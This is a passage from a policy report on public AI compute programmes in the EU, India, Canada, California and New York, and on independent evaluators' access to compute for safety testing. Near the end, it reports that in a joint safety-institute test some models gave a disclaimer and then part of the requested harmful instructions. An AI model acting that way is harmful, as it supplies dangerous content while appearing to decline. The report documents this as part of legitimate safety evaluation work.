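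The EU will be a fairly small customer. Its payments can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing hardware, and paying that much wouldn't necessarily buy 17 percent of the computing time. At a medium site, the EU and the states would together spend €200 million over five years. If a GPU-hour costs about €2, that buys 20 million hours a year, or 9 percent of what 25,000 chips can deliver running non-stop. The true share may be lower, because EuroHPC also wants managed services, which usually cost more than raw chips.

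Across all seven sites, the first phase would buy around 200 million GPU-hours a year on the same assumption, about four times the capacity of Isambard-AI. That is enough to change the argument about risk, since 25,000 chips could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in less than two weeks. Operators must make best efforts to give public users one undivided block of capacity for very heavy jobs such as training a large model.

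The Council's 2025 text makes the EU's computing time free for public bodies, companies working on certain EU-funded research, and private innovation by small and growing companies. It also lets EuroHPC give free time to European projects that develop open frontier models, with the projects chosen by competition. In return, those projects must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The text doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous abilities first.

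### Who may own and supply a Gigafactory

Each consortium needs a lead company, the coordinator, that is established in the EU and effectively controlled by EU states or their citizens. The company that runs the site must also be established in the EU, and its qualified staff or the coordinator's must carry out critical operations there. Other members can come from outside the EU, including from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, so American companies can join a consortium but can't lead it.

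KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC in a letter that March to reject consortia in which large non-European cloud providers hold a dominant position. The rule on coordinators partly meets that request. But the tender also invites hyperscalers to be anchor customers, and exempts the capacity they rent from the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site.

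Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that requiring bidders to show demand for their capacity undermines the programme's purpose, because the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory are likely to be the ones whose dominance the programme should reduce. The think tank cites the Commission's finding that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new European data-centre space because their contracts bring operators a faster return. But EuroHPC requires a plan with deadlines for widening the customer base. It also expects European-controlled software to be running within four years of opening, but only encourages European chips.

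Open Future's criticism seems right about sovereignty, and the arrangement it criticizes could plausibly lead to capture. An operator with one huge tenant and one public customer buying a tenth of its hours will probably listen more to the tenant. The criticism seems only partly right about safety, because one condition in the tender applies to hyperscalers too. Every site must screen the people and companies that ask for access, and EuroHPC applies this to the whole facility "without exception", including capacity that a cloud company rents and resells. Agreements with foreign users that could threaten the EU's interests or security need approval from a public governance body that includes the Commission and the paying states.

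This comes closer to a risk review than anything in the AI Factories, but it looks at who the user is and where they come from, so a European company training a dangerous model would probably pass. It is still useful evidence about bargaining power, because the public side obtained a rule that binds the entire site through only a minority purchase.

The wording on safety is thinner. EuroHPC wants each Gigafactory to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", and to that end bidders must give three assurances about jurisdiction: that their data will stay in the EU, that their operations will fall under EU law, and that foreign entities will not be able to interfere. The project also "shall be implemented in compliance with" the EU's data protection law and the AI Act, which would bind the operator anyway. Evaluators consider legal compliance when they score a bid, alongside its technical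 quality, finances and price.

The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform goes further in advertising the call, promising that AI developed in Gigafactories "will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics". The published requirements for operators don't include a test of whether a customer's model meets these standards. They do include safety tools in the ready-made AI services that make up between 40 and 50 percent of the first public purchase. These tools filter unsafe output and help check compliance with the AI Act. They will help a town council that uses a chatbot, but they don't amount to an independent evaluation.

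### The call at the end of 2026

EuroHPC opened the AI Gigafactories call on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* lists eighteen member states in the joint purchase, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. The Netherlands and Austria, which both host AI Factories, aren't among them.

In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is less worrying than it sounds, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for contracts of this size rarely submit early. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-sized bids to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets and commit their share. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of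 Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December deadline for large sites and required anyone who had already submitted a bid to resubmit it through a new link.

In *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, Stan (2026) reported in mid-November that Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage firm Skeleton would bid together.

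Public money is the less certain part. Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is firm. The other €4 billion, which would pay for the expansion to full size, depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments haven't agreed on. Winning bidders then have up to eighteen months to open their sites, so the first will probably not start before 2028. By then a 40,000-chip site will be far behind the largest private ones.

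### The AI Office has no share

The Council's 2025 text reserves computing only for EU-funded research projects, which get guaranteed availability and priority in the queue. Neither that text nor the tender's description of the public purchase mentions a share for the AI Office or for outside evaluators who might help it enforce the AI Act.

This matters less for closed models, because the AI Office can demand access to them through an API or even to their source code. For testing commercial models, that legal right would be more useful to Europe than a reserved share of compute.

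A share would be more useful for open-weight models and for experiments like Geodesic's, where chips and staff are the limit. The EU is now offering free computing to people who will train open frontier models, whose weights nobody can recall after release. The AI Act will require developers of the most capable of these models to evaluate them, among other duties. But a government that pays for the training also has a good reason to pay for an independent test.

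It would cost little, since one percent of the first-phase purchase would be about 2 million GPU-hours a year, worth around €4 million and ten times what AISI gave Geodesic. The AI Office could rent that much from a commercial cloud, but then it might be testing a company's model on that company's own machines. A European-controlled operator is a better choice, although its biggest customer may also be a hyperscaler. The Council's 2025 text calls for stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when a technology supplier belongs to the consortium, but it doesn't extend them to anchor customers.

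Reserving a share of the EU's computing time wouldn't need a new law. The AI Office could use that time for free because it is part of a public body. EuroHPC's board, where the Commission has half the votes, can also write special rules for projects it considers strategic or related to security. The operators wouldn't have to agree, since the hours already belong to the public side. A requirement that a Gigafactory's private customers submit models for testing would be much harder to add now, because bidders accept the published contract terms when they bid. It would be more realistic to add it during the negotiations over the second phase.

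The AI Office doesn't need to wait for a Gigafactory either, because EuroHPC already controls half the time on the AI Factory machines. Outside evaluators can use them today on the same terms as everyone else. In two working days, a small European testing company could get 5,000 GPU-hours through the Playground track, enough to run the full HELM tests on one open model. The lack of conditions helps safety research here, because the company doesn't have to prove that it is doing safety research. The place-of-establishment rule could still shut out experienced American evaluators such as METR, and a larger European group would have to compete with companies building products.

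## Subsidised private computing in India and Canada

India and Canada have tried vouchers, with which the state pays part of a user's bill with a private company. This is a lighter arrangement than the EU's, which will buy time on its Gigafactories and also has a say in who builds them. Davies and Vipra (2024) noted in *Mapping global approaches to public compute* that Chinese cities run similar voucher schemes, which cut the price for start-ups and researchers by 40 to 50 percent. Vouchers risk subsidising incumbents, and Davies and Vipra warned in a later study that they also do nothing to reduce a country's dependence on foreign chips.

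### How India sets the price

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion, or about $1.2 billion at ₹87 to the dollar). That August the government invited cloud companies to apply to join an approved list, and 19 submitted bids, according to a ministerial reply in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

The companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) gives the lowest bids, which the scheme uses as its reference prices. One H100 cost ₹153 (about $1.76) an hour on demand and ₹134 with a one-month commitment. Intel's much weaker Gaudi 2 cost ₹58. Two H200s cost nearly five times as much as one, which suggests that few companies competed for some configurations.

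The government then pays up to 40 percent of the bill, which lowers the price of an H100 to ₹92 an hour, the figure it quoted in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Officials more often quote ₹65 an hour, but that is an average over all the chips on the list, including cheap ones that are better at running finished models than at training new ones.

The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, describes how users apply. (Amazon's cloud business supported the project.) Anyone who wants no subsidy and needs at most 5,000 GPU-hours on up to 50 chips gets a light check. Established researchers get their hours automatically if chips are available, while students and start-ups need an approved institution to vouch for them. Every larger request, and every request for a subsidy, goes to a committee that scores the project's clarity, national importance,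 social benefit and team. Every month, the committee publishes the projects it approves and the subsidy each one gets, which is more than Britain publishes about AISI's share.

India has a review process that could assess risk, and it already examines large projects more closely. But none of the four criteria concerns the harm a model could do, and a small subsidy request gets the same scrutiny as a very large training run.

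### 38,000 chips and few users

The Indian government wanted 10,000 GPUs and had listed more than 38,000 by February 2026, the Press Information Bureau reported. The list counts chips that companies have promised to make available, whether or not they are in use yet. In mid-2025, only about 17,300 of the more than 34,000 listed GPUs were running, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Jio, one of India's biggest companies, had not installed any, though its deadline was still some weeks away.

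By November 2025 the portal had signed up 194 users, including 62 researchers and academic institutions, 55 start-ups and small businesses, and 42 government bodies. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that 237 projects had approval for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). All 38,000 chips could deliver that in about ten days. The total almost certainly leaves out the companies building national models, since the largest of them was reportedly given about 18 million GPU-hours alone.

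A letter that IndiaAI sent to its providers, obtained by The Economic Times, gives a better measure. According to an essay on veda.ng that reports the figures, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs and the scheme had assigned 12,638 to users, who were using 7,418, or 22 percent of the committed total. The Centre for Society and Policy gives a higher number of allocated chips, 22,754 in November 2025, so the two sources probably count allocation differently. In March 2026, Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* also put use at a fifth, and attributed the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users who couldn't afford their share of the bill.

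The last of these applies only to vouchers. British researchers queue for Isambard-AI partly because it is free, while an Indian university group must pay at least 60 percent of the price. Singh (2026) interviewed people in the industry for *India's AI compute race*, and users had other complaints. Leases last at most seven days, which is awkward for longer training runs, and many of the chips suit inference better than training. One cloud consultant said that more than 60 percent of the start-ups asking for access want to run models for customers, and that founders want predictable access as well as cheaper computing.

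GPU uptake hadn't improved much by the autumn. In October, a senior official told Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published later that month, called domestic capacity "severely underutilized" even at subsidised prices.

### What the builders of national models owe

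India treats a smaller group of companies differently. It invited proposals for foundation models, the large general models that others adapt for particular uses, and had chosen 20 by August 2026. The best known is from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up picked in April 2025 to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam has since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

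The terms concern language, openness and, at least for Sarvam, equity. The models have to be trained on Indian data, and the selected proposals stress the country's many languages. Sarvam and another company, Soket AI, promised to make their large models open source, but applicants keep the intellectual property in whatever they build.

The equity term is more unusual. Sarvam reportedly used 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of ₹247 crore, of which the state paid ₹99 crore (about $11 million), or 40 percent. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* had reported that model builders would get their training compute free. In return for the subsidy, Sarvam issued the government debentures, a form of debt, which must later convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* put the expected stake at 1 to 2 percent.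 Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion in June 2026, so on paper the stake is worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy.

Britain's Sovereign AI Fund can also take shares in companies, but it describes compute as non-equity support. India attaches a return obligation to computing time. Sarvam accepted it and still raised $234 million in the first part of its funding round, which shows that such an obligation need not deter a start-up or its investors.

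A safety test would have been a smaller demand, and the government had an obvious body to run one. It announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in early 2025, at the same event as the first list of GPUs and the call for national models, according to NeGD (2025), the government's digital agency. Yet the published terms for model builders don't mention testing by the institute, before or after release. Sarvam's models are well behind the frontier, so the lack of testing probably hasn't let anything dangerous through. But the institute has missed an easy chance to practise on models whose makers already owe the government something.

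Limited funding may be part of the reason. According to figures on veda.ng, the mission's budget for "Safe & Trusted AI" is about ₹20 crore over five years, or 0.2 percent of the total. Sarvam's subsidy alone was nearly five times the safety budget.

Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that he would start by giving researchers in safety and multilingual language processing a baseline allocation with very little paperwork. That is close to a reserved share, and India is well placed to try it. Evaluation is mostly inference, which the idle chips do well, and unused hours can be set aside without taking them from anyone.

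### Canada pays more for Canadian clouds

Canada announced its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with up to C$2 billion in three parts. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers and up to C$700 million was to draw private investment into data centres. The remaining C$300 million was for the AI Compute Access Fund, the part that resembles India's scheme.

The fund opened in June 2025 to companies with fewer than 500 employees, and offered between C$100,000 and C$5 million per project. Companies found their own cloud suppliers, as the fund didn't list providers or fix prices. The government paid up to two-thirds of the bill if the supplier was Canadian, and up to half if it was foreign, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

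Gaia-X had ownership rules with no funding attached, while Canada turned the same preference into a discount that every applicant would notice. A government could do the same for safety by offering a higher subsidy rate to companies that let a public body test their models. Testing would be voluntary, and companies that refused would still get some support.

The strategy's largest early award went to one company, Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models for businesses. It was promised up to C$240 million towards computing in a new Canadian data centre, which the American company CoreWeave was to build and run. That is around 15 times what India reportedly spent on Sarvam. The programme was described as "sovereign", and the government had just set out to reduce dependence on American companies, but the award helped Cohere become a customer of one, though its data would stay in Canada.

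The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the strategy, with C$50 million over five years. None of the strategy's three parts was earmarked for it, and it can't use the fund, which is for small companies. Its most plausible source of public compute is the supercomputers, but unlike AISI in Britain, it would have no guaranteed share of them.

### The price of a 100,000-hour evaluation

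Suppose somebody wants 100,000 H100 GPU-hours, about half of what AISI gave Geodesic, to evaluate several open-weight models. In India, the lowest listed price comes to ₹15.3 million. For Canada, the table uses the EvalEval article's $2.50 an hour, since the fund sets no price. All amounts in the table are in US dollars.

| | Full price | User pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, maximum subsidy | $176,000 | $106,000 | $70,000 |
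| India, no subsidy | $176,000 | $176,000 | nothing |
| Canada, Canadian cloud | $250,000 | $83,000 | $167,000 |
| Canada, foreign cloud | $250,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |

Even at the maximum subsidy, the Indian state pays well under half of what Canada pays towards a Canadian cloud, and a little over half of what Canada pays towards a foreign one. The Indian user's bill falls between those of Canadian users of the two kinds of cloud. If $2.50 is a fair market price, slightly more than half of the Indian user's saving comes from the providers' low bids rather than the subsidy. The providers bear that part of the cost, which helps explain why they have been asking for better terms.

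Eligibility for these prices matters more than the prices themselves. An Indian university group could apply, but the committee might grant it a subsidy of less than 40 percent, and the seven-day limit on leases would split a six-week project on 100 chips into six leases. That is tolerable for evaluation, which consists of many short jobs. A Canadian university group couldn't use the Access Fund and would have to apply for time on the national academic machines, which are free but shared with every other science.

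Either way, a small testing company would have to find about $100,000 before paying any staff or fees for closed models. On EuroHPC's Large Scale track, the same hours would be free. Vouchers are therefore a poor way to support independent evaluators, who have no product to sell and can't recover their share of the cost from customers. A state that wanted to help them with vouchers would need to cover the full price, which at Indian rates would be $176,000 for a fairly large project.

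### Who ends up with the subsidy

The subsidy lowers the user's bill, but the cash goes to the provider, and a good part of it then goes to the chipmaker. In India the provider mostly isn't a hyperscaler. Yotta, an Indian data centre company, supplied nearly 17,000 of the 34,333 GPUs on the list in mid-2025, according to Mint. Jio and Tata Communications, which belong to two of the country's largest business groups, are also on it. The warning about incumbents is therefore about half right. The hyperscalers aren't among the named suppliers, though some of the money can still reach Amazon because one supplier, Vensysco, offers Amazon's AI chips. The scheme also depends heavily on Yotta, which itself depends on Nvidia.

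By February 2026 IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore for all its work, or 3.9 percent of its five-year budget. With so little spent, it is hard to argue that companies have captured the programme.

The changes of October 2026 are better evidence. The providers asked to sell their listed chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picks up, and the government agreed. In the next bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government will also buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it later, instead of paying part of the bill when a user requests computing time.

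If that covers every hour of every chip, it comes to 438 million GPU-hours. At the example prices an official gave, ₹57 to ₹168 per GPU-hour, the bill would be between ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore. The upper figure is over two-thirds of the whole mission's budget, though the actual purchase may well be smaller. The main attraction of vouchers was that the state didn't pay for idle chips. India is about to take on the risk of paying for them when four-fifths of the existing chips are unused. I would call this partial capture, because the providers' forecasts were wrong and taxpayers are covering for them. A more charitable explanation, which Cloudwatt's history supports, is that no company would install chips for such a small market without a guaranteed buyer.

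The worldwide sales also raise a safety question. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI developers short of chips to want India's spare capacity for as long as American export controls do not fully cover remote use. The officials who explained the change discussed price and profit but not who the customers might be. EuroHPC requires screening for every Gigafactory user, including the tenants of its tenants, and India could ask the same of companies on its list.

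India probably could no longer get Yotta to accept such a rule. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported in August that the company was ordering 95,000 more Nvidia chips, over five times as many as it had supplied to the scheme a year earlier. A supplier that size can leave the list if it dislikes the terms, and the state would be left with no machine. India seems to have noticed the problem, since it has ordered its own system for a government data centre in Delhi, though at 1.1 exaFLOPS that system is small.

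Terms for users are much easier to change later than terms for suppliers. Each allocation is a new decision, so India's committee could add a question about dangerous capabilities next month, and Canada could do the same with each new round of its fund. With vouchers, the state loses control over suppliers, and the time to regain it is before signing a long contract such as India's five-year purchase. If the ministry kept one percent of those hours for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, the institute would have about 4.4 million GPU-hours, more than twenty times what Geodesic received, on chips the state would have paid for anyway.

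## California's CalCompute

India and Canada paid for computing without setting safety conditions, while California set a safety goal but has not built the computing. A state law of September 2025 calls for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". More than a year later, the cluster does not exist, and there is probably no money even to plan it. New York proposed a shared AI machine at almost the same time as California and had one running within a year.

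### One cluster, two bills

CalCompute first appeared as a small part of SB 1047, a contentious bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the bill's main duties for developers of the most advanced models: safety protocols, detailed risk assessments, annual audits and a report on any incident within 72 hours. The bill would also have created a regulatory board.

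Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of how people use them. The veto also blocked CalCompute, although the dispute had been about the bill's rules for developers. CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, a commentary from the following year, complained that many people had overlooked the cluster and urged lawmakers not to let the idea fade.

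CalCompute was initially a larger part of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Nagar and Eaves describe an early version with only two provisions, one of them CalCompute, and call it far less controversial than its predecessor. The other provision protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Lawmakers then required large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They did not restore the audits or the regulatory board. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

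The bill's sponsors, the groups that promoted it, help explain why it combined a public cluster with rules for developers. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, lists three: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Economic Security California Action belongs to a movement that campaigns for public investment and against monopolies, which fits the cluster. The Secure AI Project works on AI safety policy, which fits the rules, and Encode campaigns on technology policy more broadly. The combination was probably a bargain between allies with different priorities.

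Putting CalCompute in the same bill as the safety rules helped both groups of supporters. The safety groups could answer the charge that they only wanted to burden the industry. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed the published frameworks under "Transparency" and CalCompute under "Innovation". The campaigners for public computing got their cluster into a bill that was certain to attract attention, a year after the cluster proposal had failed to become law.

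I doubt that CalCompute did much to win the governor's signature, though, because it was in both bills and he vetoed one of them. The signed bill's milder duties on developers better explain the difference.

There was also a case for the pairing on its merits. If developers have to publish what they do about safety, somebody outside their companies should be able to check it, and a public cluster would help. But SB 53 gives CalCompute's users no right to test the models of the developers it regulates, and those developers have no obligations to the cluster.

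### What the law requires

The section of California law on CalCompute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, sets up a 14-seat consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency to design a computer, but doesn't order anyone to build it.

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Universities, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
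| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary, a member of the governor's administration, therefore picks a majority of the members. No seat is reserved for an AI safety specialist, though one could be appointed as a technology expert or an ethicist.

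The word "safe" appears only in the statement of purpose. The consortium must pursue that purpose in at least two ways, by fostering research that benefits the public and by widening access to computing. Neither requires testing a model or studying how to control one. A cluster used entirely for crop forecasts and medical imaging would comply, as would one that gave half its hours to alignment research.

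The law requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and train its users, and to sit within the University of California (UC) if possible. This rules out a scheme made up only of vouchers or donated credits, the models used in India and in much of the American pilot. UC may accept private donations, so a technology company could still help pay for the platform.

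The consortium's only product is a report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, after which it dissolves. The report must cover seven subjects:

- the cloud computing that California already has
- what CalCompute would cost, and who might pay
- how to govern and run it
- who may use it, and how to choose among users and projects
- the state's technology workforce
- any planned partnerships with companies and other outside bodies
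- how to give priority to existing public employees

A safety condition would fit most naturally under the fourth item. There the consortium could recommend reserving a share of compute for independent evaluators, requiring a risk review for large requests, or neither. Supplier terms would fit under the sixth, which so far requires only that partnerships follow the rules on ownership and location.

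### Where it stands in December 2026

The section's last sentence makes all of this operative only once the Legislature appropriates money for it. The developers' duties have no such condition and took effect in January 2026. Companies pay most of the cost of meeting those duties, while the state has to pay for CalCompute.

The state did plan to spend money on the law's regulatory half. For the 2026–27 budget, the governor requested a permanent post and $360,000 in one-time money for the Department of Technology, and committee staff recommended approval, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April. The department must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, and its first report is due on the same day as CalCompute's. The agenda has no item for CalCompute, and neither does the committee's list of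 the agency's requests from 28 May, when the subcommittee was settling the budget.

*General Government and Statewide Issues*, a chapter of California's final budget summary, doesn't mention CalCompute either. The chapter covers significant changes, so it might omit a small sum, but it does list $1 million to extend Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and $400,000 to attract new industries such as AI.

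The main reason for caution is a later amendment, the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), passed on 1 September. It changed one of the Government Operations Agency's spending items and several of UC's, and those changes could include money for CalCompute. If they do, UC doesn't seem to have done much with it. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), a CalMatters story from 23 November, found that UC was considering its own AI computing but had made no formal proposal.

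A shortage of funds is part of the explanation. The Legislature's budget analysts expected deficits in the coming years and recommended cutting even a $4 million programme of teaching grants. Still, planning CalCompute would be cheap, because the consortium's members are unpaid and a few staff for a year would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. California had set aside $25 million for a semiconductor design centre in Sunnyvale, which collapsed because of a change in federal policy, and in May the governor proposed returning that money to general funds. A small fraction of it would have paid for the report.

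The consortium had not been appointed by May 2026 because there was no appropriation, according to UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does*. In August, the official register of reports owed to the Legislature still listed the due date as 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed, according to State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. With less than four weeks left, an official report is very unlikely. If there was no appropriation, missing the deadline won't break the law, because the section that sets the deadline never took effect. If lawmakers fund the consortium next year, they would also have to set a new deadline.

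### The report that may appear anyway

The UC CalCompute Coalition, an alliance of students, alumni and faculty, campaigns for the appropriation and puts forward candidates for the consortium, so it isn't a neutral source. Its partners, listed in its *What Is CalCompute?*, include Encode, Secure AI and the Economic Security Project, and overlap heavily with the sponsors of SB 53. Its account of the missing consortium is still believable, because it matches the budget papers and is bad news for the campaign.

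The coalition's account of its own role is less reliable. It has also tried to raise money under the name CalCompute on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. There it promises to write "the comprehensive report that Senate Bill 53 calls for" and claims to have a mandate. It says that it isn't a government agency, but the law requires the report to come from the 14-member consortium, so anything the coalition delivers on 1 January will be an advocacy paper arranged under the same seven headings.

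The paper could still be useful, because the coalition's questions about safety are better than those in the law. The coalition wants to work out whether someone could abuse the cluster, what safeguards different jobs need, and how easily open-weight models can go wrong. It also wants to compare and attack such models itself. It asked for $10,000 to rent computing for this and other research, plus $3,700 for AI writing and research tools. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $10,000 buys 4,000 hours, less than a European start-up can get through EuroHPC's smallest track.

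### What campuses want

California's universities already share some computing. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), which will also lead the federal resource's operations centre, runs a network called CENIC AIR with the non-profit that connects the state's campuses to the internet. Colleges buy and house their own hardware, and the two organisations operate it. By March 2026 the network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses (SDSC, 2026). Isambard-AI has about five times as many chips, all in one machine, which matters for training.

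In the latest request from campuses, California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to build a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a fraction of what commercial services do. Some technology leaders at the universities also want to reduce the risk to their data. Cost and data risk are mostly reasons to replace ChatGPT. UC, meanwhile, has announced another agreement to give its students ChatGPT. As inewsource reports them, the plans have no link to safety research.

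If the colleges get their funding, California may have public AI computing created outside the CalCompute law. The law's purpose clause and its rules on who sets the terms of use wouldn't apply.

### New York's machine

Empire AI had a budget from the start. New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the state agreed that spring to contribute up to $275 million. The founding members were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the SUNY and CUNY public university systems, and the Simons Foundation, a private science funder. Members and donors were to provide the rest of the money. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts the total at $400 million, roughly the lifetime cost of Isambard-AI. A first, fairly small machine was running at the University at Buffalo before the end of 2024.

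New York had several advantages. The members of its consortium had a direct interest in getting the machine and were putting in their own money, and one had a campus to house it. The project also faced little opposition because Hochul hadn't tied it to any regulation of AI companies.

The consortium's purpose is less clearly defined than its finances. Nagar and Eaves describe it as giving the state's leading universities access to computing for "certain responsible AI research", and they found in 2025 that public details were limited. "Responsible" can cover safety, but people also use it to mean fairness, privacy, or AI that does some good. Hochul cited jobs and public benefit as well as responsible research when she promoted the project. None of this commits the consortium to reserving a share of its computing for evaluators or to a risk review.

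Access through membership helps some safety researchers. An alignment group at Columbia or NYU can request time on the machine as other members' researchers do, without having to persuade a minister that its work is a national priority. A non-profit testing firm in Brooklyn has no obvious way to get access. Empire AI may well have produced useful safety work, but the general description of its purpose doesn't show how much. A yearly count of projects by subject would make that clear.

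### Which half is easier to add

On the evidence so far, a safety researcher is better off in New York, where an open machine can run safety experiments even though it has no safety purpose. California's CalCompute clause has a safety purpose but hasn't yet produced a machine, or even a recommendation.

California's law has some lasting value because it remains in force. A single line in a future budget would activate the consortium, whose seats and list of questions the law already sets. That money would pay only for the report. Lawmakers would then need to approve a far larger sum for the cluster, likely over $200 million for something like Isambard-AI, and the word "safe" would have to stay in the text and keep some practical meaning through both rounds of bargaining.

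New York has less to do. Whenever the state pays for more capacity, it could make the money conditional on reserving a share of the new hours for independent evaluation. No member would lose time it already has, and the state would be negotiating before it paid. Britain did much the same with the grant for Isambard-AI. The universities might object that every earmark reduces what they can do with the expansion. That is true, but one or two percent would be a small concession for a machine that the state largely paid for.

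## Evaluators and safety researchers who rely on others' computing

Reserving a share of New York's machine for independent evaluators would give them chips, but they would also need access to the model, test questions, software to run and score the tests, skilled staff, and money that lasts longer than one project. Other organisations usually supply some of this, often including the company whose model is being tested.

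### Designing a test and being able to run it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator's position along four dimensions. Power is control over the evaluation. Access is the terms on which the evaluator gets its resources, such as who is eligible, how long support lasts and whether the evaluator can run the model itself. Adequacy is whether the test is good enough, including whether it suits the setting where people will use the model. Independence is the ability to choose what to test, publish the results, repeat the test on later models and probe hard, all without risking the supply of resources.

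They divide power into two parts. Design authority is the right to decide which harms to look for, which tasks to set and how to score the answers. A team has infrastructure authority if it controls the computing, data, funding and model access for as long as its funding runs, and no provider can take them away at will. A foundation's grant therefore counts as the team's own resource, while credits from a cloud company count partly at best.

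The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for AI evaluations concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their differences by discussion. They relied on public documents, so the sample favors well-documented projects and isn't representative.

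| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two, which had no African evaluator |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Partly the team | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |
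| African team | Nobody, as the project ran no models | 2 | Limited to the team's own analysis |

No team that designed its own evaluation but relied on others to run it achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test, so the individual cases are more informative than the pattern.

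The two teams that achieved independence did so cheaply. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It used about 20 GPU-hours, worth $50 at $2.50 an hour, funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets for testing whether models recognise sentiment, using their own computers, some paid cloud time and volunteers. Both teams worked with models they could run themselves, so neither needed a company's permission to access a closed model. Their independence may therefore owe as much to the kind of model they studied as to who owned the chips.

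Hardware wasn't always the obstacle. A Barcelona team used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries to test whether its image model worked outside Europe, and the whole study ran on one ordinary graphics card. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but none is credited with designing the study or analysing the results. Free GPU-hours would not have helped the hospitals unless they also had people trained to use them and a say in the study.

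### Kenya in the international joint tests

This division of labour might reflect a lack of money in Africa. To check this, Adan and colleagues looked at the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members are mostly rich. The network has published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The researchers recorded what each institute did in each test, which gave 29 records for ten institutes.

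The first documented role for Kenya, the only African member, was in the second exercise. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages on its own testing platform, using over 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff wrote the Kiswahili analysis and marked the Kiswahili answers. In some of them, a model gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the marking guide and the software that calculated the scores.

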